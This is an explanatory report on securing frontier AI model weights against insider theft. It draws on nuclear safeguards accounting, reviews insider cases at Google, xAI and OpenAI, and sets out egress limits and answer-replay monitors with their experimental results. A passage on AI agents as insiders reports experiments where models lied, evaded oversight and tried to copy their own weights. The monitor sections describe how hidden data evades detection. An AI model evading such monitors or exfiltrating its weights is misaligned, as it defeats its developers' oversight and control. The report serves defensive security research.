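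A rough significant quantity for weights would therefore be the smallest amount of data from which a capable thief might recover a dangerous model. At half a byte per weight, the two-terabyte model shrinks to 500 gigabytes. If a thief could repair the loss of a fifth of that data, the threshold would be 400 gigabytes, or 20 percent of the original files' size. The repairable fifth is invented, and a company would have to test its own models to find the real figure.

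Such a threshold would be less stable than the IAEA's. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a reasonable benchmark for any plant in any year, but each model would need its own figure, which would fall as compression improved. The threshold would also not cover distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers without access to its weights. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this to build its R1 model.

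The threshold gives the defender one advantage over a slow thief. An employee who steals plutonium a few grams at a time can keep stealing from later batches, but someone who copies weights a little at a time has to finish before the company deletes that model, because weights from its successor may not work with those already taken. A company that promptly deletes unused models and their backups could leave the thief with an incomplete set.

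### What a company can still account for

An AI company can keep a balance of authorised copies even though it can't keep a useful balance of bytes:

copies now = copies before + copies made − copies deleted

Computers can count copies exactly, so there is no measurement error to allow for, and a discrepancy of even one copy needs an explanation. A register would record where each copy is, who is responsible for it, why it exists and when it should be deleted. Nuclear plants treat sealed containers in much the same way.

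Someone other than the custodian should confirm each deletion. Otherwise an employee could record a backup drive as erased and take it home, and the records would still balance, much as Smirnov's did at Luch. Searching the network for unregistered copies would catch careless employees, but a thief could encrypt his copy or split it up to evade the search. If the company encrypts its weights and releases the keys from a central system, it can at least record every request to decrypt a copy.

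A register would not have stopped Fuchs, who had every right to hold the reports he had written. The company also needs a record of who reads the weights, and a short record is easier to check. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI labs doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best models. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he calculated that if 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance of no leak is only about 36%. This assumes that the 50 act independently, but the company can reduce the risk by removing access from people who don't need it.

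Lee's case shows that records are useless if nobody acts on them. His transfers left traces on the laboratory's computers for five years before the FBI looked.

An engineer may be authorised both to hold a copy of the weights and to read it, so neither record would look wrong. To steal the weights, he would still have to get them out over the network or on a drive, so the company can measure how much data leaves its systems and match it against approved transfers.

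## Insider cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented by an insider at an AI company, because it led to a criminal trial. Ding, a software engineer, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Google was already logging its employees' file transfers, but it took 19 months for anyone to search the logs and find his uploads. He took chip designs and data-centre software, not model weights. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an insider stealing the unreleased weights of a leading lab's model.

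### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped the graphics processors (GPUs) in its data centres run efficiently. GPUs are widely used to train AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it.

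A Google engineer copied text from company files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google had software to catch data leaving the company, but prosecutors said his method helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the software was less likely to recognise a new PDF than the original file. He continued until May 2023, uploading more than 500 files in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes what he took as over 2,000 pages on Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

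Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He didn't tell Google about either company. Security footage later showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China. Google had a system that was supposed to raise an alert if an employee's badge and internet address were in different places. Prosecutors didn't explain in the indictment why it missed him. He may have hidden his location or stayed off the network.

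Google caught Ding once, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him within a week, and Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the 500 earlier files, and Google apparently did not check its logs for them. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. The trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and therefore after he signed the statement.

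The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip on 29 December about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as a chief executive. They locked his laptop, reviewed his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Like several of the Russian uranium thieves, Ding was exposed when he tried to make money from what he had taken. Google's logs were poor at detecting the theft, but once the company knew whose records to read, it could use them to reconstruct what he had done better than any uranium plant could have.

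Ding's method would not have worked for model weights. Even at one megabyte a page, a high estimate, 2,000 pages would total two gigabytes, a thousandth of a two-terabyte model. At the rate he uploaded files, copying the whole model would have taken more than 900 years. His success is therefore weak evidence of whether Google would have noticed someone copying a model, but it does show how long an employee with authorized access could keep taking small amounts.

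In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that those charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

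The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They also cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

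Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That may be a fair description of Ding's business plans, but it is less reassuring when applied to the theft itself, because Google missed it for 19 months.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had joined the company in 2024 and helped develop and train its chatbot, Grok. xAI alleged that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and, on 25 July 2025, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later. xAI also alleged that he renamed and compressed files and deleted records of what he had done.

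The company said it discovered the copying on 11 August, when staff reviewed logs from software meant to detect data leaving its systems. It also said that, at a meeting a few days later, Li admitted taking files and covering his tracks. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and did not establish that Li had stolen anything. The public allegations centre on confidential files and code, not on Grok's weights.

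If xAI's account is right, its monitoring found the copying after 17 days, much faster than monitoring had worked at Google. Perhaps that is because an engineer leaving for a competitor is an obvious person to check. But by then Li had been gone for two weeks. Seventeen days would be a reasonable time for a nuclear plant to notice a slow loss of powder, but it is far too long for an AI company, because stolen weights could be running on someone else's machines the same afternoon.

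### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September, roughly two days before the discovery.

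The accused is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room, cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates, and a hidden camera later filmed him checking the device. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify the device and who had planted it. Investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia.

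He is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is expected to begin in January 2027, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

In arguing that he should stay in jail, they have also alleged that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). They also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The judge found it troubling that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever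 the amount.

Even so, on 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that he was assuming their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A bail hearing decides whether a defendant is likely to flee or endanger people, and Tse was describing what the government could show in November.

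OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly opened or copied out its weights, code or customers' data. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) presents this as the company's position at the time. Some coverage instead claimed that nobody had taken any weights. The reliability of OpenAI's narrower statement depends on the logs it examined and the time it had to examine them. For example, Google would have had no indications of the 500 files on the day Ding signed his statement.

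OpenAI found the recorder quickly because it was a physical object in a place where it didn't belong. A search of the room would have found nothing if the same person had memorised a conversation or copied a file that his job allowed him to read.

### Two leaks of shared weights

Model weights have leaked in two well-known cases, both after the developer had given them to outsiders. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly between computers. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked them.

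In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help identify a file's origin. The leak shows that people will use a compressed copy if they can't get the full one.

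The people who leaked these models may have had authorised access, so the word "insider" fits them loosely. Neither had to get secret weights out of a guarded data centre, so their cases don't show how an employee would do it. The leaks came to light because the leakers published what they had, whereas a spy or a rival company would have kept quiet.

| Case | What was taken | Access | Time before discovery | What revealed it | Status |
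|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights that Meta had shared with researchers | Probably an approved researcher | About a week after release | Public posting | Leaker never publicly identified |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an old model | Customer's employee | Unknown | Public posting | Confirmed by Mistral |
| Ding, Google | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | Authorised for his job | 19 months from first upload | Tip, then a search of logs | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing |
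| Li, xAI | Confidential files | Engineer who worked on Grok | 17 days | Review of logs | Allegations in a civil suit |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Possibly conversations; contents of the recorder not public | Engineer with no right to enter the room | About two days | Staff found the device | Charged; pleaded not guilty |

### Why the lack of cases proves little

The absence of any confirmed theft may mean that the labs' security works, that few employees want to steal weights, or both. But copying weights removes nothing, so a later inventory would not reveal the theft. A company that misses the transfer may never learn of it, and one that does learn of it may tell nobody.

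If a company has a 30% chance of discovering a theft of weights and discloses 30% of the thefts it discovers, each theft has a 9% chance of becoming public. If there had been five thefts, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be about 62% (0.91^5). With 20 thefts, it would be about 15%. Both 30% figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each theft stays secret or becomes public independently of the others. Still, it suggests that the lack of publicly known thefts is some evidence against dozens of thefts but hardly any against two or three.

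The low rate of disclosure is plausible. The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal message system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual.

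Ding's case nearly stayed private too. When Google first caught him uploading files, it settled for a signed promise that he had deleted them. Without the tip about Beijing, the matter might well have ended there, and Ding would have been working for a competitor in China with no public record that he had taken anything.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to directly address the security of frontier models' weights. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

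The law mentions insiders but sets no minimum safeguards against them. A company decides what its framework should contain and then has to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. It could require two people to approve every access to the weights, or leave engineers with access largely out of its threat model, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. The company may also redact parts of the published version to protect its security or trade secrets.

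Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An engineer could therefore sell a complete model to a foreign government without triggering that provision, provided nobody was hurt. If someone were hurt a year later, the company would still have to connect the injury to the stolen copy. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

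New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, including the published framework, and seem to have adopted its injury condition.

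Two other sets of rules may cover a theft that injures nobody. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. American stock-market rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, so disclosure depends on the company's own judgement.

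American nuclear plants normally have an hour to report a theft and a day to report an alarm they can't explain, whether or not anyone has been injured. Their regulator therefore receives many reports of losses that turn out not to have happened. California's regulator may not hear about an actual theft if nobody was hurt.

The nuclear duty could not be applied unchanged to weights, because they have no inventory difference to report. The nearest equivalents would be a large transfer out of a data centre that nobody can match to an approved purpose, or a copy missing from the company's register. Neither state requires companies to report these. SB 53 does protect employees who disclose certain catastrophic risks, so if somebody noticed a theft and the company kept it quiet, a member of the security team might reveal it.

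### AI agents as insiders

It is unclear whether California's "internal parties" include AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using the company's tools and passwords. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 policy memo by Pistillo and three co-authors, argues for treating them as insiders. AI models already have authorised access to sensitive data and networks in some government agencies, and in experiments they have lied, evaded oversight and tried to copy their own weights. The memo acknowledges that behaviour in contrived tests may not recur in real use. It argues that most insider-threat rules refer to "a person", and so may not cover a model that does what a person would be dismissed for. It recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would still prevent harm if the model got past both. The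 memo concerns government agencies and their contractors, but the argument seems at least as strong for an AI lab, where an agent might work on the same network that holds its weights. Its claim that human and AI insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" is too strong, because an agent has no family that someone could take hostage, and a company can record every command it issues. But two copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, so having one approve the other's requests would give much less protection than a second person does.

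## Tests of methods that detect weights leaving a data centre

To catch stolen weights as they leave, a company can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them and check the model's answers to customers for hidden data. Anthropic already uses such limits and has built a prototype of the check, but nearly all the published evidence about the check comes from small open models.

### Limits on outgoing data

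Model weights are large, and most of a model's legitimate outputs are small. A two-terabyte model takes up as much space as about a billion two-kilobyte answers. Security engineers call data leaving a system egress, and a cap on it an egress limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that a company might be able to set this limit low enough to stop an attacker who had completely taken over its servers from getting the weights out, while still sending customers their answers. Such a limit is also fairly simple to enforce.

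The least time a thief needs is the size of the model divided by the cap.

| Cap on outgoing data | Least time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a ten-gigabit line with no cap) | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 1.44 megabytes a second | 16 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |

The third row is roughly the data rate that a group of 72 chips needs to answer customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that one chip running a large model produces at most around 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), and that a token compresses to about two bytes. For 72 chips, that is 1.44 megabytes a second (72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can shrink a stolen copy, so all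 the times in the table could be shorter in practice.

A cap on outgoing data protects less as the company gains customers. A data centre with 100 such groups has to let out 144 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would get the weights out in less than four hours.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on egress, or outgoing data, in May 2025 with the other ASL-3 protections. Most of those protections follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic described the egress limits as experimental. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company hoped to lower the limits until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It did not give a figure for the limits or say how far they were from that goal.

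Anthropic said that the work had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also said it was still reducing exceptions to and bypasses of its security controls in general. An exception to an egress limit could be serious, because a thief could send the weights out through a backup service that is allowed to send terabytes.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and would enforce the cap in hardware. A physical device would limit how much data leaves each of the Weight Enclaves that hold the most sensitive models. The limit would hold even if a thief controlled every computer inside and nobody noticed. The company would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Because these are physical objects, nuclear methods such as seals, searches and a second person in the room would apply to them.

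The draft's cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping those outputs small, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. They are mainly considering a company that uses its best models for its own research and so has far less to send than one with millions of customers. Carrying data between buildings by hand could also make it impractical to train one model at several sites. The draft does not specify how low the cap should be.

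Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments show why it is hard to choose a traffic limit. They measured traffic between two machines for a different purpose, to tell whether chips were training a model or only running one. Text answers stayed well below a limit of one megabyte a second. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading the model onto the chips exceeded the limit. A limit that suits images therefore leaves much unused capacity when customers want text.

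To catch thefts that stay below the cap, the company has to look for them in ordinary traffic, using almost the same calculation that nuclear plants use to detect missing plutonium. Suppose a data centre normally sends out 20 terabytes a day, with a standard deviation of one terabyte, the equivalent of a plant's sigma-MUF. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest theft that the company could detect 95% of the time from the daily total is 3.29 terabytes, which is more than the whole model. Knowing what the traffic is for helps more than measuring it precisely. If the company can match 19 of the 20 terabytes to approved transfers and the remaining one varies by 5%, the smallest detectable theft falls to 0.16 terabytes.

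### Replaying the model's answers

A model that serves customers has to send them text, however low the cap on outgoing data. A server that has been tampered with could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of its answers to an accomplice posing as a customer, and the volume of traffic would look normal. Inference verification is meant to detect such answers by rerunning the same request on a trusted machine.

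A replay is possible because the randomness in a model's answers can be reproduced. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses random numbers to pick one. Those numbers are generated from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A trusted machine with the same weights, request, settings and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If the customer received a different token, the company needs to find out why.

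The explanation is often rounding. Computers round their results as they add, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and chips change that order according to how busy they are. The difference hardly ever matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. In one experiment, researchers sent the same request to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers continued in two different ways at about 5% of the points they reached, and in more than two ways at 0.2%. With a small Llama model on the researchers' own machine, the answers branched at only 0.2% of points.

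A single innocent difference would make an ordinary replay write a different answer from that point on. The trusted machine avoids this by checking each token in the context of the words the customer received before it. Because it already has the complete answer, it can check every position in one pass, which takes several times less computing time than writing the answer.

### A ceiling on what answers can carry

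In November 2025 researchers, some of them at the MATS programme, published a full design for this kind of check and tested it on four open models. In their system, a gateway records every request, answer and seed. An isolated server replays a random sample, and security staff investigate large discrepancies. The company could then restrict a customer's output, take the affected machine out of service, or hold answers back until they pass the check.

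The checker scores each token by how likely an honest server would be to produce it with that seed, allowing for rounding. It classifies plausible tokens as safe, implausible tokens as suspicious if they were still among the model's most likely choices, and all other tokens as dangerous.

The team did not try to guess what an attacker would do. They calculated how much he could convey at most. If the checker would accept only one token at some position, the server has no choice there and can convey nothing. If it would accept two, the choice between them can convey one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In general,

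bits at one position = log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

so eight acceptable tokens give three bits. With no check at all, a typical vocabulary allows about 16. Adding up the positions gives a ceiling for the whole answer that holds for any method of hiding data, provided the checker works as intended.

The four models had between 3 and 30 billion weights. The team gave them 500 requests from real chatbot conversations and limited each reply to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, the ceiling was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. Much longer requests, of up to 12,000 tokens, made the results only slightly worse.

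The one-day figure is for a server that sends only weights, and customers would notice because they would receive gibberish. An attacker who wanted the answers to read normally would need more than a day even without the check, so the check would slow him down by less than a factor of 200. With the check, he would still need at least 200 days.

The team's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01% per token. A terabyte of text contains very roughly 250 billion tokens, so a company that checked a terabyte a day could get up to 25 million false flags daily. Checking only a random sample of answers makes the number manageable. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the company will check, just as nuclear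 inspectors open cans at random so that no one can predict their choice. The team left each company to decide how many flags, from which customers or machines, should trigger an alarm.

### Pooling the evidence

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested four open models and found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that the replay did not reproduce. An alarm that responded to any mismatch would therefore go off almost immediately. (Warr works at Anthropic.)

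The monitor built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also measures how close the choice between tokens was. Rounding is a good explanation for a mismatch if the two tokens nearly tied, but a poor one if the replayed token won by a wide margin. For each answer, the monitor records whether there was any mismatch and whether any mismatch exceeded each of six increasingly wide margins. The researchers used 125 honest answers from each model to choose the margins and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers exceed them.

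The monitor keeps a score for each of these seven results, starting at 1. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch above a certain margin, and that a leak would raise this to 40%. An answer with such a mismatch is four times as likely if there is a leak, so it multiplies the score by 4. An answer without one is two-thirds as likely (60% against 90%), so it multiplies the score by 2/3. While the server is honest, the average multiplier is

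0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

and the score has no tendency to grow. With a leak, 20 answers might include eight with such a mismatch. The score would then be 4⁸ × (2/3)¹², or about 505.

How much a leak would raise the rate isn't known in advance, so the real monitor estimates this from earlier answers. It averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The threshold comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, the chance that it will ever reach 200 is at most one in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for an unlucky calibration sample, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. A nuclear plant that tests 20 balances separately at two sigma has a 60% chance of at least one false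 alarm.

The monitor was tested against two attackers, both of whom control which tokens the server sends. The less informed attacker does not know the seed, so he can't tell what the replay will produce. The better informed attacker knows the seed and can keep most of his changes within the ordinary noise. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 answers, made by shuffling and resampling a set of 250. The last column of the table covers three leak rates, from slowest to fastest.

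| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Less informed attacker: median answers before alarm | Better informed attacker: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The less informed attacker hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught the leak in every stream. The better informed attacker hid only 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token. The monitor did well against this attacker on two of the models once the leak was fast enough, but almost always failed on the other two. On OLMoE, it caught fewer than 2% of streams even at 0.046 bits per token.

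The two difficult models produce more mismatches at wide margins even when no one is stealing weights, which makes an attack harder to detect. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which different parts of the model handle different tokens, and a small rounding difference might send a token to a different part. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

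No honest stream set off the alarm, but the 1,000 streams for each model are reshufflings of the same 250 answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The 1% bound depends on the mathematics and its assumptions rather than on this result.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 classification as a simple alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It missed the less informed attacker completely, because his tokens counted only as suspicious. It also went off on nearly every honest stream, because even a very low false-positive rate per token is far too high for an alarm that a single token can trigger. The test is slightly unfair, since the 2025 team had not proposed using the classification this way, but it does provide a check on their false-positive rate. On the Llama model, 98.4% of honest streams set off the alarm, which implies that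 about four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. Four in some 52,000 tokens is about 0.008%, consistent with the published figure of under 0.01%.

### The match with nuclear accounting

Most parts of the 2026 monitor have a counterpart in a plutonium plant.

| Nuclear accounting | Checking a model's answers |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Rounding differences between machines |
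| Sigma-MUF, estimated from the plant's instruments | Mismatch rates, estimated from honest answers |
| Instrument bias | A change in chips, software or requests since calibration |
| Protracted loss | A slow leak spread over many answers |
| Cumulative sums, such as Page's test | Scores that build up from answer to answer |
| Inspectors' own measurements of a random sample | Replay of a random sample on a trusted machine |

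In both cases a patient thief tries to keep each removal within the noise, and the defender responds by adding up evidence that would be too weak on its own. The AI company has an advantage because it can easily collect more data, whereas a plant that wanted a hundred times as many measurements of its plutonium might have to stop production. In the experiment, a result appeared in 10 of 125 honest answers, or 8%, but the sample was so small that the defender had to assume the true rate might be as high as 19%. The monitor does not flag a leak that stays below the higher figure. With 12,500 honest answers and the same 8%, the cautious estimate would be about 9%, so the attacker could leak much less without being detected.

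More data doesn't help if conditions have changed, just as more weighing doesn't help a plant with a biased scale. If customers start asking different questions or engineers install new chips, the honest mismatch rate shifts for every later answer. The 1% bound holds only if the calibration still applies, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such changes may require recalibration. The company would also have to be sure that nobody was already leaking data during calibration. Otherwise the leak would become part of the monitor's baseline, much as Smirnov's thefts fit within the 3% loss allowance at Luch.

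The new monitor can also be slower than Page's test to detect a leak that starts late, because it estimates the current mismatch rate from its whole history. The experiment could not show this, since every leak in it began with the first answer. Suppose the honest rate is 10%, the cautious estimate is 15%, and a leak that raises the rate to 40% starts after 1,000 honest answers. By the published formula, about 200 more answers would pass before the average rose above 15% and the monitor's score could begin to grow. Page's test doesn't have this problem, because its score can't fall below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A company could restart the new monitor every week, but every restart would bring another chance of a false alarm.

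### How long an undetected leak would take

A leak that escapes the monitor may still be too slow to be useful. At 0.03 bits per token, the monitor missed every stream from Qwen3-30B. Suppose that somebody leaks a two-terabyte model at that rate from a group of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens a second:

72 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 21,600 bits, or 2.7 kilobytes, a second

At that speed the theft takes about 23 years. If the attacker controlled 100 such groups, it would take 86 days.

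The theft would take 86 days only if the accomplice received every answer the data centre sends. Answers go to whoever asked, so if he accounts for 1% of the traffic, the theft again takes 23 years. He would need about 530 trillion tokens in all, which would cost him about $2.7 billion at half a cent per thousand, the upper end of what running a model was estimated to cost in 2024. That is more than ten times the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra.

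The experiment also stopped at 250 answers, whereas the theft would involve more than a trillion. Over that many, even a tiny excess above the cautious estimate would eventually set off the alarm, but an excess that stayed below the estimate never would. The number of honest answers the company uses for calibration therefore matters a great deal.

The same rate is fast enough to leak small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the experiment. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key, so companies should keep such keys away from the machines that generate answers for customers. By contrast, a few grams of plutonium are worth little to a bomb-maker until he has collected kilograms.

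### From the laboratory to a working service

Both experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, while the largest commercial models may have trillions. Real services are also noisier, because a busy server produces variation when it handles many requests together. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues removed much of this variation by running one request at a time. The difference between the commercial service and the researchers' own machine in the GPT-4o mini experiment suggests that the variation could matter a great deal. Many companies also speed up their models by letting a smaller model draft several tokens for the larger one to accept or reject. The 2025 team explained how to extend their check to this technique but did not test the extension.

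The experiments favoured the attacker by giving the accomplice the model's probabilities along with its text, which the accomplice needed to recover the data. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, and Google is phasing out the option for its newest models. Withholding them would stop the leaks used in the experiments, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think a slower leak could work without them.

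The check also depends on accurate records. If the compromised server could write one answer in the log and send the customer another, the replay would find nothing wrong, just as false inventory figures can bring a plant's MUF to zero. The 2025 team therefore assumed that the logs were secure, the checking server was trustworthy and data could leak only through the text. An attacker who could signal through the timing of answers would evade the check.

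Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems so that it can detect changes on the way. The signatures have caught one fault, which was harmless and extremely rare. The company did not publish detection or false-alarm rates, so the report shows that such a check can run on a large service but not how well it would catch a thief. Anthropic had said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

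The results for the better informed attacker are more relevant to a company worried about its own employees, because an engineer who maintains the servers may well be able to read the seeds. The company can make this harder by generating the random numbers on a separate system that the engineer can't reach, and by having people who don't run the servers handle the calibration and the logs.

An engineer with access to the weights may not need to hide anything in the model's answers. He could copy the files from a backup or a development machine while the answers to customers stayed genuine. Ding took files out of Google by uploading them from his work laptop, which replaying a model's answers would not have revealed. An egress limit would slow a copy of the full weights over any network connection it covers, but it would not stop an engineer from carrying them out on a drive. Against that,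 the company has to rely on two-party authorisation, its register of copies and a search at the door.
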